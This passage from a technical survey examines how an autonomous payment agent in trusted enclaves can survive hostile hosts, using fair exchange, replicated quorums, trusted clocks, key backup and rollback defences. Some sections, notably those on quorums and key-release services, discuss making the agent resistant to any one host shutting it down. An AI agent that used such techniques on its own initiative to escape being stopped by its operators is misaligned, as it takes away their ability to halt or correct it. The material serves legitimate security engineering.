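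That can still be a valuable lead. If a cheat cuts the connection when its own enclave is due to open in round 8,192, the other enclave may not open until round 16,384. If each round lasts one second, the cheat could have the result to itself for over two hours. Choudhuri and colleagues criticise the scheme because the cheat chooses how long the delay will be. The scheme also depends on a trusted clock. When they built their prototype in 2017, SGX's specification included trusted time, but the services behind it were not active.

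Two parties cannot sign a contract fairly if only one side has a clock. Pass and colleagues build on an older argument about ordinary computers. If a fair protocol existed, the party due to send the last message could withhold it and still obtain the other's signature, because it has already received everything it needs. Fairness requires that the other party can then obtain a signature too, so the last message is unnecessary and the parties can drop it. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the parties can obtain each other's signatures without any contact, which is impossible if signatures are secure.

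This argument fails when both parties have enclaves with clocks, because each removal can lengthen the wait, and after enough removals the wait becomes impossibly long. If only one party has an enclave, the other runs its side of the protocol on an ordinary computer, where it can skip the waiting by simulating the passage of time, so the argument works again.

A fair coin flip between a client and a server needs less. The enclave on the server spends two rounds setting up a private channel with the client, sends the coin in round 3, and shows it to the server's owner only in round 4. If no coin arrives in round 3, the client flips its own. The owner can still block the message but must decide before seeing the coin, so blocking it can't bias the result. Without a trusted clock, the owner could convince the enclave that round 4 had already come, and see the coin before deciding whether to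 block the message.

Choudhuri and colleagues avoid both clocks and unequal waits by adding a public bulletin board. Anyone can post to the board, nobody can erase an entry, and each entry gets a rising sequence number and a proof of publication that nobody can forge. Their two-party protocol works as follows:

1. The two enclaves agree on a secret key and on a window of sequence numbers.
2. The parties run an ordinary, unfair joint computation that gives them the result in encrypted form.
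3. Each party sends the other its half of a random password.
4. Either party can post the complete password on the board. An enclave decrypts the result only when it receives proof that the password appeared within the window.

A dishonest party might take the honest party's half of the password in step 3 and withhold its own. To read the result, the cheater has to post the whole password where the honest party can find and use it too. If the cheater posts nothing, neither party learns the result. The window stops the cheater from waiting until the honest party has given up watching.

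The prototype used Bitcoin's blockchain as the board and required six consecutive blocks as proof. A cheating party with enough computing power could forge those blocks privately. Choudhuri and colleagues put the cost at about $28,000 a block in July 2017, or roughly $168,000 for six. If someone broke the enclaves, the parties would lose fairness, but their inputs would stay private because the joint computation relies on separate cryptography.

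For the payment agent, these results apply to an exchange such as a signed payment for a signed shipping order. If the supplier has its own enclave and can reach the board, a hostile host cannot obtain the shipping order while withholding the payment. The host can still prevent the exchange altogether, because fairness rules out only one-sided results. The proofs' protection for an honest party also assumes that its own enclave keeps running, which an agent on a hostile host cannot count on.

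### Several hosts

A bulletin board is useful only if it stays online. Allen and colleagues describe a blockchain as a public log that many machines maintain by agreeing on the order of its entries, and note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade. An agent can get similar protection from replication, in which copies run on several hosts and agree on each step before any of them acts.

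The number of hosts this takes depends on how the bad ones behave and how long messages can take. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out the minimum for a group that must reach agreement although up to *f* of its members are faulty:

| What a faulty machine may do | Delay always within a known limit | Delay limited, but the limit is unknown or holds only eventually | No limit on delay |
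|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | Any number may fail | 2*f* + 1 | Impossible |
| Lose messages | Any number may fail | 2*f* + 1 | Impossible |
| Anything except forge signatures | Any number may fail | 3*f* + 1 | Impossible |
| Anything, with no signatures in use | 3*f* + 1 | 3*f* + 1 | Impossible |

The last column shows the theorem of Fischer and colleagues. With no limit on delay, stopping a single machine at the wrong moment can leave the group waiting forever, even if the network eventually delivers every message. The theorem covers protocols that must always finish, but protocols that use random choices can instead finish with probability 1.

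The middle column, partial synchrony, is the closest to the internet, where messages usually arrive promptly but aren't guaranteed to. In a group of *n* machines, up to *f* may never answer, so the group has to be able to act on answers from a quorum of *n* − *f* machines. Any two quorums share at least *n* − 2*f* machines. To prevent two quorums from making contradictory decisions, at least one of the shared machines must be honest. Up to *f* of them may be faulty, so *n* − 2*f* must be at least *f* + 1, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Signatures don't lower this threshold, because a faulty machine can sign two contradictory messages and send them to different places. If faulty machines can only stop or lose messages, one shared machine is enough, and the threshold is *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

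Enclaves can reduce the required group size to the smaller number. If every host runs attested code that numbers its messages and never signs two different messages with the same number, a hostile host cannot make its machine send conflicting messages. It can only halt the enclave or drop messages, which are the faults in the table's first two rows. The host must also be unable to restore an old copy of the enclave or start a second one, because either could sign a different message under a number already in use.

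Suppose the payment agent runs on seven hosts. Without trusted hardware, tolerating f faulty hosts takes 3f + 1 hosts, so the group tolerates two faulty hosts and needs a quorum of five. Any two quorums of five share at least three hosts, at least one of which is not faulty. With sound enclaves, tolerating f faulty hosts takes 2f + 1 hosts, so the same group tolerates three faulty hosts and needs a quorum of four. Tolerating three without enclaves would take ten hosts.

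The quorum also determines how many hosts it takes to shut the agent down. With a quorum of five, any three hosts can do it by switching off their machines, because only four remain. With a quorum of four, it takes four hosts. One or two hosts can't stop the agent in either case, so replication removes a single host's power to shut it down.

The smaller quorum gives less protection if an enclave fails, because two groups of four may share just one machine. If someone breaks into the enclave on host 4, they can use it to approve a payment to supplier A with hosts 1, 2 and 3, and a conflicting payment to supplier B with hosts 5, 6 and 7. A quorum of five would prevent this even if two enclaves were broken into.

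Replication can also make random choices fair. Moran and colleagues note that parties with an honest majority, such as four of seven hosts, can flip a completely fair coin if they have a channel that delivers the same message to everyone. Cleve extended his limit to larger groups, so if four of the seven cheat, they can bias the coin by quitting.

None of this guarantees payment by noon. The protocols of Dwork and colleagues never produce contradictory decisions, however late the messages are, but they guarantee a decision only some time after the network stabilizes. If it doesn't stabilize until half past twelve, the payment is late even though all seven hosts are honest. Guaranteeing a deadline requires a known limit on delay, and a host that starves or censors its copy beyond that limit counts as one of the *f* faulty machines.

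The thresholds also apply only to what the deployer has replicated. The seven copies might get different answers from a language model, so they have to agree on one recorded answer before they act. If they all use the same model provider, that provider can stop the payment by itself. Any quorum must also be able to use the wallet key, which means copying the key to the machines or splitting it among them.

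The theorems assume that no more than *f* hosts are faulty, whatever the reason. How likely that is depends partly on whether the hosts fail independently. If each of the seven hosts is down one per cent of the time, independently of the others, three or more are down together about once in 29,000 checks, and four or more about once in 2.9 million. But if all seven are in one data centre that is itself out of service a thousandth of the time, the agent stops at least once in a thousand checks, whichever quorum it uses. A deliberate shutdown can also cause seven faults at once, if one company owns all the machines or seven owners obey the same order.

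## Laboratory tests of delay, false time and guaranteed running time

Guaranteeing a deadline requires a known limit on delay. Researchers testing Intel servers have recorded waits of many minutes even without a hostile host. Other experiments show that a host can deceive an enclave about how much time has passed. A few research designs set a firm limit on delay, but on processors much smaller than those in a cloud.

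### How late an enclave can wake

Yuhala, Göttel and colleagues (2025), in *On Real-Time Guarantees in Intel SGX and TDX*, studied enclaves for industrial control software, where a correct answer that arrives late can count as a failure. They used a standard Linux test program that sleeps until a set time and records how late it wakes. Each test ran for an hour on four processor cores, first on an idle machine and then beside programs that loaded the same cores with messages, timer interrupts or demands for memory. The SGX server had an eight-core Xeon Gold 5515+ processor and the TDX server a 28-core Xeon Gold 5520+.

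| Where the test program ran | Average delay, idle | Longest delay, idle | Longest delay under load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 5 microseconds | 18 microseconds | 7.8 milliseconds |
| SGX, through a WebAssembly runtime | 17 microseconds | 1.7 milliseconds | 18.6 minutes |
| SGX, through Gramine | 62 microseconds | 4.4 milliseconds | Never woke |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 26 microseconds | 990 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds |
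| TDX virtual machine | 137 microseconds | 50 milliseconds | 1 second |

WebAssembly runtimes and Gramine are software layers that let existing programs run inside SGX. Both add delay because a program has to leave the enclave whenever it needs the operating system. Each crossing can take up to 14,000 processor cycles, or about four microseconds on this server.

Memory caused the worst results. When the load program claimed 64 gigabytes, all the memory the server had set aside for enclaves, the system spent its time moving enclave pages in and out, and the program under Gramine missed its wake-up. When the load program claimed four gigabytes, the longest delay was 2.9 milliseconds. TDX raised the average delay, but its longest delays were no longer than an ordinary virtual machine's. The ordinary virtual machine had unexplained pauses of about a second even when idle, so encryption cannot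 be the main cause of those pauses.

A host could run the same memory-intensive program on purpose, and its records would show a busy server. If the payment agent tried to wake at 11:45 and was delayed by 18.6 minutes, it would start work after 12:03. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) notes that a host can freeze a process for as long as it needs to, so a deliberate pause has no upper limit.

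### What an agent uses a clock for

The payment agent needs the time to know whether noon has passed, to reject expired certificates, and to decide when to stop waiting for a model provider's reply. An agent with several copies may use leases, which are rights that expire at a set time. One copy might hold the right to sign payments for an hour, after which another may take over. If the first copy's clock runs slow, that copy keeps signing after its hour is up, and two copies act at once.

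Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023), in *About Time*, sort the time available to an enclave into five levels. Fernandez and colleagues describe four of them:

- The weakest gives readings that never go backwards, which is enough to put events in order.
- The next comes from an honest clock on another machine, but the host can delay the answer.
- A local clock is stronger, because the host has to interrupt the enclave to delay a reading.
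- With the strongest, the host can neither interrupt nor delay the reading.

An SGX enclave has trouble measuring time reliably. Intel deprecated SGX's trusted-time function in 2020. Enclaves on newer SGX processors can read the timestamp counter, a number in the processor that rises at a fixed rate, without going through the operating system, but the host can change the counter while the enclave is interrupted. Intel's AEX-Notify feature runs code chosen by the developer when the enclave resumes, so the enclave can detect the interruption but not measure how long it lasted.

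Interruptions are also too common for an enclave to treat each one as an attack. Fernandez and colleagues counted 1,000 in about four seconds on an ordinary Linux system. After they tuned the system to avoid interrupting the enclave, 1,000 interruptions took over ten minutes. Even then, the longest uninterrupted run was about 1.6 seconds.

Many servers have a separate security chip, the TPM, with its own clock. The chip's owner can set that clock to run up to 32.5 per cent fast or slow, an error of up to 78 minutes over four hours.

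### Enclaves that check each other's clocks

Triad, the system that Fernandez and colleagues built, uses three enclaves on different machines, on the reasoning that interruptions will rarely hit all three at once:

1. Each enclave keeps a running copy of the time, based on its timestamp counter.
2. After an interruption, it marks its time as tainted and stops answering requests.
3. It asks the other two for the time, and either can answer if its own clock has run without a break.
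4. If all three clocks are tainted, the enclaves ask an outside time server.

Each enclave also compares the counter with the number of instructions it can execute in two milliseconds and shuts down if the two differ by more than five per cent. In a 500-second run without attacks, the enclaves took about 307 million readings from their own counters, 1,730 from each other and one from the outside server. The three clocks were wrong by less than half a millisecond on average and by 28 milliseconds at worst.

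Triad also puts a bound on the error in a time reading that a program requests just as the host interrupts the enclave. If the interruption lasts Δ and the exchange of messages with another enclave takes RTT, the error is at most

ε = Δ + RTT.

If the host freezes the agent from 11:40 to 12:10, the agent can learn on waking that it is 12:10, but it cannot tell when in that half hour an event took place.

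Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025) tested Triad under attack, which Fernandez and colleagues had not done. For *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, they rebuilt it from the published description and ran three enclaves on a 32-core SGX server. The weak point was calibration, when an enclave exchanges messages with the time server to measure how fast its counter runs. The host can delay those messages, and the enclave cannot distinguish a late message from a counter running at a different speed.

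The researchers interfered with one enclave's clock calibration, making the clock lose 91 milliseconds every second in one test and gain 113 in another. If an agent set its clock at 8:00 a.m. and never corrected it, the slow clock would show 11:38 at noon. The fast clock would show noon at about 11:36, and the agent might give up on a payment it still had time to make. A copy of the agent with the slow clock and a one-hour lease to sign would treat the lease as valid for 66 minutes.

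The fast clock also caused timing errors in enclaves on honest hosts. To stop time from running backwards, Triad has an enclave adopt another's time whenever that time is later than its own. As soon as the two honest enclaves began to have frequent interruptions, they requested the time from the compromised one, and their clocks jumped forward by about 35 milliseconds. The clocks kept jumping after later interruptions. Other enclaves that requested the time from these two would also have picked up the error. The attack did not make the service less available, so a customer who monitored only for outages would not have detected it.

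*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025), a successor to Triad, lets enclaves check one another's clocks but never copy them. Each enclave sets its clock gradually from a time server. In a group of 2*f* + 1 enclaves, each needs agreement from *f* of the others before it gives out the time. It repeats this check at least every second and a half, even if the host never interrupts it. Under attack, the compromised clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, whereas Triad's lost 93 milliseconds every second in the same experiment. Enclaves with fast clocks failed the check and stopped giving out the time.

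Honest enclaves in the TriHaRd test could supply the time for 99.98 per cent of the test, but the attacked one could do so for only 60 per cent, because the host had to keep interrupting it to hide the false clock. The test ran on one server, and the researchers used code inside the enclave to imitate the host's changes. Triad and TriHaRd both assume a host that wants the time service to keep working. TriHaRd makes it much harder to deceive an enclave about the time, but a host that doesn't mind an outage can still prevent the enclave from getting the time.

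An agent therefore needs a rule for what to do when it has no trustworthy time. Often it can let someone else check the time. If the payment agent writes "valid until noon" into the order it signs, the supplier can check the order against its own clock. This helps even when the enclave has an accurate clock. The agent might check the time at 11:59, lose the processor for half an hour, and sign the order in its next instruction. The supplier's check would then reject the order as expired.

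### Clocks in confidential virtual machines

Protected virtual machines now have better clocks than SGX enclaves. Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, explains that without Secure TSC, a malicious hypervisor could make a guest's time run backwards or too fast. With Secure TSC, the guest reads the timestamp counter directly from the hardware. If the hypervisor shifts the counter while a TDX trust domain is paused, TDX raises an error when the domain resumes.

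In *Not So Secure TSC*, Juffinger, Neela and Gruss tested AMD's feature on an EPYC 7313P server. They confirmed that the host could not alter a running guest's clock, although it chooses the clock's frequency at launch. The guest can request the scaling the host chose from AMD's security processor. At the time of the tests, public clouds were still adopting the feature.

With such a counter, an agent can detect a pause that the host tries to hide, because the counter keeps rising while the virtual machine is stopped. The agent still has to get the date from outside. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, notes that trusted timing services inside enclaves lack secure synchronisation with outside time. The counter does limit how far a host can mislead the agent while it gets the date. If the agent sends a fresh random number to an honest time server and the signed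 reply arrives one second later by the agent's counter, the time in the reply is at most a second old. The agent can discard slower replies.

Ordinary software errors can still make a protected clock inaccurate. Dadhania (2025), in *x86/sev*, added Secure TSC to the supported features for Linux guests in January, and that summer corrected an error in how the guest calculated the counter's frequency. The error was typically about 0.2 per cent, or nearly three minutes a day.

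Secure TSC's counter also reveals how long the processor has been running. Because two servers rarely start at the same moment, two cooperating virtual machines can compare counters to tell whether they share a server. Juffinger and colleagues did this with a success rate above 99.56 per cent. They present it as a security problem, since an attacker can use it to get onto the same server as a target, and propose a hardware change that would prevent it. For now, an agent with seven copies could use the same comparison to check whether any of its supposedly separate hosts are the same machine.

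### Aion and RT-TEE

An agent with a trusted clock can detect that it has missed a noon deadline, but preventing this requires a scheduler outside the host's software.

*Aion* (Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2021) builds such a system on Sancus, a small research processor whose original version ignored interrupts while an enclave was running. It puts the scheduler, the program that decides what runs next, in its own enclave inside RIOT, an operating system for small devices. Other software on the device can't rewrite the scheduler or take over scheduling. An enclave can still delay interrupts while it does work that must not be interrupted, but the processor limits how long it can do so.

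Alder and colleagues guarantee strict deadlines for a bounded number of protected programs, with a predictable delay before each one starts. A simple schedule shows why the number needs a limit. Suppose *n* programs take turns, each for a time *s*, and each may hold off the next interrupt for at most *b*. Leaving aside the scheduler's own running time, a program that has just finished its turn waits no longer than

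(*n* − 1)(*s* + *b*).

With four programs, turns of 10 milliseconds and a limit of one millisecond, the longest wait is 33 milliseconds. With forty programs it would be 429 milliseconds, and if anyone could add more, the wait would have no maximum. The scheduler therefore has to refuse new programs once the device is full. An outsider who relies on the deadline also has to check which scheduler is running, since a malicious one could keep every program on the device from running.

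RT-TEE, which Wang, Li and colleagues presented in 2022, uses TrustZone. This feature of many Arm processors splits the machine into a normal world for the main operating system and a secure world for protected code. The secure world usually runs only when the normal world calls it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* gives a formal model of a small lookup service in the secure world. The service answers only if the normal world calls one command to submit the request and later another to get the answer.

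TrustZone also gives protected code direct access to a secure counter and timer. On newer processors, according to Yuhala and colleagues, the timer's interrupts stay entirely within TrustZone, so the main operating system can't block them. A system like RT-TEE can use the timer to regain control of the processor on schedule. Its top-level scheduler divides time between the two worlds, and lower-level schedulers divide each world's share among its programs. RT-TEE is meant for computers that control physical machinery, such as drones. These also need a protected route to their sensors and motors, because a hostile device driver could otherwise discard a steering command.

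Guaranteeing running time to protected code can cause problems for the rest of the device. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) addresses trusted code that disturbs the operating system's timekeeping because it cannot be interrupted.

These designs take scheduling away from the host's software, but someone standing next to the device can still remove its battery. They also don't guarantee delivery of messages sent over someone else's network. *End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* describes an irrigation system in which enclaves beside a field detect flooding and an enclave on another device shuts off the water. If an attacker blocks the network between them, the water keeps running even if every enclave runs on time. The designer could have the tap close whenever messages from the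 field sensors stop arriving, but then the attacker could cut off the water by blocking the network.

### What a shared server would need

Researchers started with small devices partly because these needed the guarantees most. *Enclave Computing Paradigm*, a dissertation that presents an early design for enclaves with real-time guarantees, points to networked devices in factories and cars, where a late response can be dangerous. Small devices are also easier to work with, because a controller runs a few known programs on a simple processor and its scheduler can be small enough to inspect. A later dissertation, *Interface Sanitization and Real-Time Scheduling for Enclaved Execution* (Alder, Piessens and colleagues, 2023), still describes the work on lightweight processors as a first step.

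Yuhala and colleagues consider strict deadlines "theoretically infeasible" on SGX and TDX as they stand, because the host controls both scheduling and much of the timing information. They suggest a layered scheduler for servers too, but the parts outside the enclave would need protection and continuous attestation. This would add to the code that everyone has to trust, and the attestation could cause delays. The server would also need a timer that the host could not block. Yuhala and colleagues expect fewer obstacles on Arm processors, which already have such a timer. The protected clocks from AMD and Intel help an enclave measure time but don't guarantee that it will run.

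A server would have to reserve memory as well as processor time, because the program that never woke under Gramine had run into a memory shortage. It would also have to reserve network access for any agent that must send something by a deadline.

Reservations also cost money. A server that set aside one second of every minute for the payment agent would reserve 1,440 seconds a day for a task that needs one. The scheduler could lend the unused time to other customers, but it could not promise it to them. The host would also have to give up its right to remove the agent at will.

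Yuhala and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a provider that may want to read its customers' data but has promised them reliable service and has strong commercial reasons to keep that promise. This assumption is reasonable for a factory's control software but less so for an agent whose host may have reasons to stop it.

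## Backing up keys and memory across several enclaves

Halting the payment agent for an hour may cost it one payment, but if the host never turns the server back on, the agent can lose everything in its wallet, because the only copy of the key is sealed to that server's processor. Deployers can prevent this loss by keeping backups in other enclaves, but whoever controls those backups gains some power over the agent's secrets and over whether it can restart.

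### What a permanent halt destroys

Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* why sealed data cannot move to another machine. SGX derives the sealing key from the processor and the enclave's identity, so the same program on another machine gets a different key. The developer can use either the code's fingerprint or the developer's signature as that identity. With the fingerprint, only that exact program can open the data, so even a small bug fix locks out the new version. With the signature, any program by the same developer on that machine can open it. This makes updates easier, but strangers trust the agent because its developer is locked out, and the developer could now write a new program that opens the data and reveals the agent's key.

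The host can't recover the agent's working memory either. SGX ties each encrypted page to one enclave, so nobody can copy a running enclave and continue it elsewhere. The agent has to make its own backups while it is running.

A wallet key is usually 32 bytes long and never changes. The agent's memory, such as its record of paid invoices and its notes on past orders, may be much larger and changes every day. If the agent encrypts this memory, it can store copies with any storage company and only has to protect the encryption key, so most backup designs concentrate on keys. But encryption does not show whether a copy is the latest one, which is a separate problem.

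### Copying the key to other enclaves

The simplest backup is a second enclave that holds the same key. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, or CCF, works this way. It is software for services that several organisations govern together, and Microsoft uses it in its Azure Confidential Ledger. As Howard, Alder and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Consortium Framework*, describe it, every machine in the group holds the private key that identifies the service to its users and the key that encrypts its records. A new machine gets them as follows:

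1. An operator starts the program in an enclave on the new machine.
2. The enclave sends an attestation to the group.
3. The group checks the attestation and looks for the code's fingerprint on a list of approved programs.
4. The organisations that govern the service allow the machine to join.
5. The group shares the keys with the new enclave, which holds the identity key only in its protected memory.

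Each machine also keeps the records, and a change becomes final once a majority of the machines have stored it. A group of five can lose two machines and keep running. After one failure it can lose only one more, so the operators should replace the failed machine promptly.

In *Autonomous Membership Service for Enclave Applications*, Dang and Chang (2019) describe a scheme in which an application's running enclaves approve new copies. The application's owner checks only the first enclave and gives it the secret. The running copies elect a leader, and each later copy needs approval from that leader and from a quorum of the others. In tests on 35 local servers and on Google's cloud in four regions, the scheme slowed programs by 5 to 16 per cent.

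The leader also expels any copy that stops answering. It cannot distinguish a halted copy from one whose messages the cloud company is delaying, so it sometimes expels a healthy one. The expelled copy then shuts itself down, and the others ignore anything it sends in the meantime. The cloud company can therefore shut down a copy without cutting its power, by blocking its messages for long enough.

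### Key-release services

A key-release service can hold the agent's key even when no copy of the agent is running. Suppose the host shuts down the payment agent at eleven and the deployer rents another server:

1. The new host loads the agent's published program into an enclave.
2. The enclave generates a temporary pair of encryption keys and puts the public one in its attestation.
3. The service checks the attestation and compares the fingerprint with the one in its release rule.
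4. The service encrypts the wallet key so that only the new enclave can read it, and sends it through the new host.
5. The agent downloads its encrypted memory, unlocks it and continues.

The deployer never sees the key and does not need the old host's cooperation. *The Future of Crypto x AI*, by the blockchain company Oasis, describes a version for agents in which a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's machines run jointly, keeps the key secret and passes it to the enclave. Oasis advises people not to trust an agent without a decentralised key management service. The company sells such technology, but the owner of a single server running the service could indeed switch it off, which would leave the agent with the original problem.

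### Splitting the key

Every full copy of a key is another place from which someone could steal it. Threshold sharing reduces this risk by dividing the key into *n* shares, any *k* of which are enough to rebuild it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret *s* in a polynomial

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

where the other coefficients are random and all arithmetic is modulo a prime number. Holder 1 gets f(1), holder 2 gets f(2), and so on. Any *k* points determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, f(0).

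A small 3-of-5 example uses the prime 17, so every result is the remainder after division by 17. Let the secret be 7 and the polynomial 7 + 3x + 2x². The five shares are 12, 4, 0, 0 and 4. The first three holders can recover the secret with the formula

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 − 12 + 0 = 24,

which leaves 7 after division by 17. If only the first two holders cooperate, they know that s = 24 + f(3), but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret. They have learned nothing. A real system uses a prime large enough for a 32-byte key.

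CCF uses threshold sharing as a last resort. If a majority of its machines fail at once, the group can no longer act, but one surviving copy of the encrypted records is enough to restart the service. Consortium members vote to open the new service and submit their shares to an enclave, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the records. Because the restored service may lack the latest transactions, it has a new identity key so that users can tell a recovery has taken place.

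The messaging company Signal combines splitting with copying. Its users can recover their account keys with a short PIN, and the system has to stop Signal's staff and cloud providers from guessing that PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the third version, SVR3, which Signal was still rolling out when the paper appeared. SVR3 divides the secret among Intel SGX enclaves at Microsoft, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves at Google and Nitro enclaves at Amazon. Recovery requires all three, so an attacker who breaks two of the chip designs and the clouds they run on still cannot rebuild a user's secret.

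Within each cloud, several enclaves hold copies of that cloud's part. They keep everything in protected memory and don't use sealing, so an enclave that restarts loses its data and gets it back from the others. Recovery takes 365 milliseconds on average, and the servers cost about a quarter of a US cent per user per year.

Recovery requires all three clouds, so any one cloud provider can block it. Signal accepts this because most users still have the secret on their phones and can make a new backup. An agent has no phone holding a copy, so a similar design would offer it less protection against a provider that refused to cooperate.

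### Five holders compared

Suppose an agent's deployer chooses five holders. At any given moment, each is unavailable with probability 10 per cent, and each has separately a 10 per cent chance that someone has compromised it and taken its share. If recovery needs *k* holders, the probability that it is available is

A(k) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁵⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of five. The probability that the key leaks has the same form with 0.1 and 0.9 exchanged.

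| Holders needed | Recovery available | Key leaks | Holders who can block recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (full copies) | 99.999% | 41% | All 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% | Any 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% | Any 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% | Any 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | Any 1 |

A single holder would give 90 per cent availability and a 10 per cent chance of a leak. Keeping full copies with five holders almost eliminates outages but makes a leak about four times as likely. Requiring all five holders for recovery almost eliminates leaks, but recovery fails about two times in five. Requiring any three of the five is better than a single holder on both measures.

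The best threshold depends on what the agent could lose. The payment agent misses a payment if a temporary outage delays its recovery until the afternoon. If three of the five holders lose their shares permanently, nobody can spend the money again. If the key leaks, a thief can empty the wallet within minutes, and that loss is also permanent.

These figures assume that the holders fail independently. If all five use the same processor, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every share, the 3-of-5 leak probability rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. Requiring all five holders would still leave it at 2 per cent or more. Signal uses three chip designs for this reason.

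Copying each share can recover some of the availability lost to a high threshold. In full production, each of Signal's groups has seven servers and needs five of them. If every server were down 10 per cent of the time, which is far more than real servers are, each group would be available 97.4 per cent of the time, and all three groups would be available at once 92.5 per cent of the time. With only one server in each cloud, all three would be available at once 72.9 per cent of the time.

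Connell and colleagues note that cryptocurrency wallets with divided keys are usually built to avoid having the whole key in one place. The holders can sign each payment jointly without reassembling the key. This protects the key better than a recovery service, which gives the agent the whole key. But the payment agent would then need its holders every day, and enough of them could veto any payment.

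### Old memory and duplicate agents

A backup protects the agent's memory from loss, but a host can also misuse it by restoring an old copy, which is called rollback. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an enclave that keeps a bank balance of 300. A customer sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, which leaves nothing. The host then restarts the enclave with the file saved before either payment. The file is genuine and its encryption is intact, so the enclave accepts a balance of 300 and sends another 100.

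A blockchain records the payment agent's balance, so the host cannot restore coins that the agent has spent. The agent's record of paid invoices has no such protection, so the host can still make the agent pay an invoice twice by restoring an old copy of that record.

A running program can detect old data by keeping a fingerprint of its files in protected memory. The host can get around this by crashing the program first, which erases the fingerprint. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROLLBACCINE* that the program then cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

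The host can get a similar result by running two copies at once. According to Briongos and colleagues, SGX doesn't limit how many enclaves with the same code can run on a machine or give them a way to tell each other apart, and all of them can open the same sealed files. If the payment agent may spend $1,000 a day and keeps its running total in memory, two copies can spend $2,000 a day while each stays within its limit.

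Briongos and colleagues examined the designs of 72 SGX applications and found 14 that a host could exploit by running duplicate enclaves. Eleven of these had no protection against rollback or duplication. The other three used a counter that only goes up, which prevented rollback but not duplication. Databases were vulnerable most often, with nine of 14 affected. Agents often keep their memory in a database. One of the vulnerable applications was a key management service.

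An agent is easier to duplicate with a key-release service than with sealing. Sealing confines duplicates to one machine, but a service that gives the key to any enclave with the right code lets anyone who can rent a suitable server start another copy. The old host may also still have the original. If it shuts down the agent, the deployer starts a replacement, and the host then restarts the original, the two agents may each pay the supplier.

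One remedy is for the service to grant a lease to one copy and refuse the key to any other until the lease expires. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases to control how many copies of a program can start. A lease is only as reliable as the agent's clock, which a host may be able to slow down. Briongos and colleagues built CloneBuster, which detects copies without special hardware or a trusted outside service. Each copy repeatedly fills the same part of the processor's cache and measures whether another copy has displaced its data. This method is highly accurate, but it only detects copies on the same machine.

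### ROTE and Nimble

The obvious defence against rollback is a counter that survives a restart. The agent adds one to the counter whenever it saves its memory and writes the new number into the file. After a restart, it rejects any file whose number doesn't match the counter. SGX offered such counters until Intel withdrew them. Matetic and colleagues found that each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds. In a separate test, *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), which describes a service that records the latest version of a program's files, measured 13 increases a second. Matetic and colleagues also found that the memory behind the counters wore out after about 1.05 million writes. A program that saved its state four times a second would reach that limit in three days. The payment agent, which saves once a day, would never reach it, but the host could delete all the counters by removing a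 battery or reinstalling Intel's software.

ROTE replaces the counter on one machine with counters held by a group:

1. When the agent saves its memory, an enclave on its machine raises the agent's counter and sends the new value to enclaves on the other machines.
2. They store the value and send it back.
3. After a second round of confirmations, the agent saves its file with the new number.
4. After a restart, the agent obtains the counter from the group and compares it with the number in the file.

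A group that must tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* unresponsive ones needs *f* + 2*u* + 1 members, so four machines can tolerate one of each. Saving takes one or two milliseconds longer on a local network and hundreds of milliseconds longer across distant data centres. Matetic and colleagues show that a host can defeat the protection only by resetting every machine in the group. That is a strong guarantee if the machines have different owners, but a single owner could reset them all.

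ROTE's group has a fixed membership. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes a system for analysing private data in enclaves, says that being able to change the members is critical for production systems. Servers break and need updates, and a group that cannot replace them eventually has too few left to answer requests.

Nimble, which Angel, Basu and colleagues presented in 2023, adds this ability. It keeps a log of fingerprints in ordinary cloud storage, while small enclaves called endorsers keep only the latest entry for each user. When the payment agent saves its memory, it sends the fingerprint to Nimble, and a majority of endorsers sign a receipt. After a restart, the agent sends a fresh random number and gets back the latest fingerprint. A majority of endorsers sign the fingerprint and the number together, so the host can't reuse an old reply. If the agent's file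 doesn't match the fingerprint, the agent rejects it.

To replace the endorsers, the cloud company has a majority of the old ones sign their final state and erase their signing keys. The new endorsers start work only after verifying those signatures and confirming that they have the latest entries. This prevents the company from starting a new group with an old history.

Angel and colleagues measured the costs on Microsoft's cloud with three endorsers in separate data centres:

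| Operation | Measured result |
|---|---|
| Save or read, with the log in a server's memory | Median under 2.5 milliseconds, about 50,000 requests a second |
| Save, with the log in replicated cloud storage | Median 30 to 40 milliseconds, occasionally up to 2 seconds |
| Replace all three endorsers, 100,000 logs | 0.8 seconds without service |
| Replace all three endorsers, one million logs | 7.1 seconds without service |

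These delays hardly matter to an agent that makes one payment a day, but the order of its steps matters more. If it records a payment before sending it and the host halts it in between, its records will wrongly show after a restart that it has paid. If it sends the payment first, a halt before it updates its records can lead to a second payment. The agent can avoid both errors by saving the exact signed payment before sending it. After a restart it sends the same payment again, and the blockchain accepts it only once.

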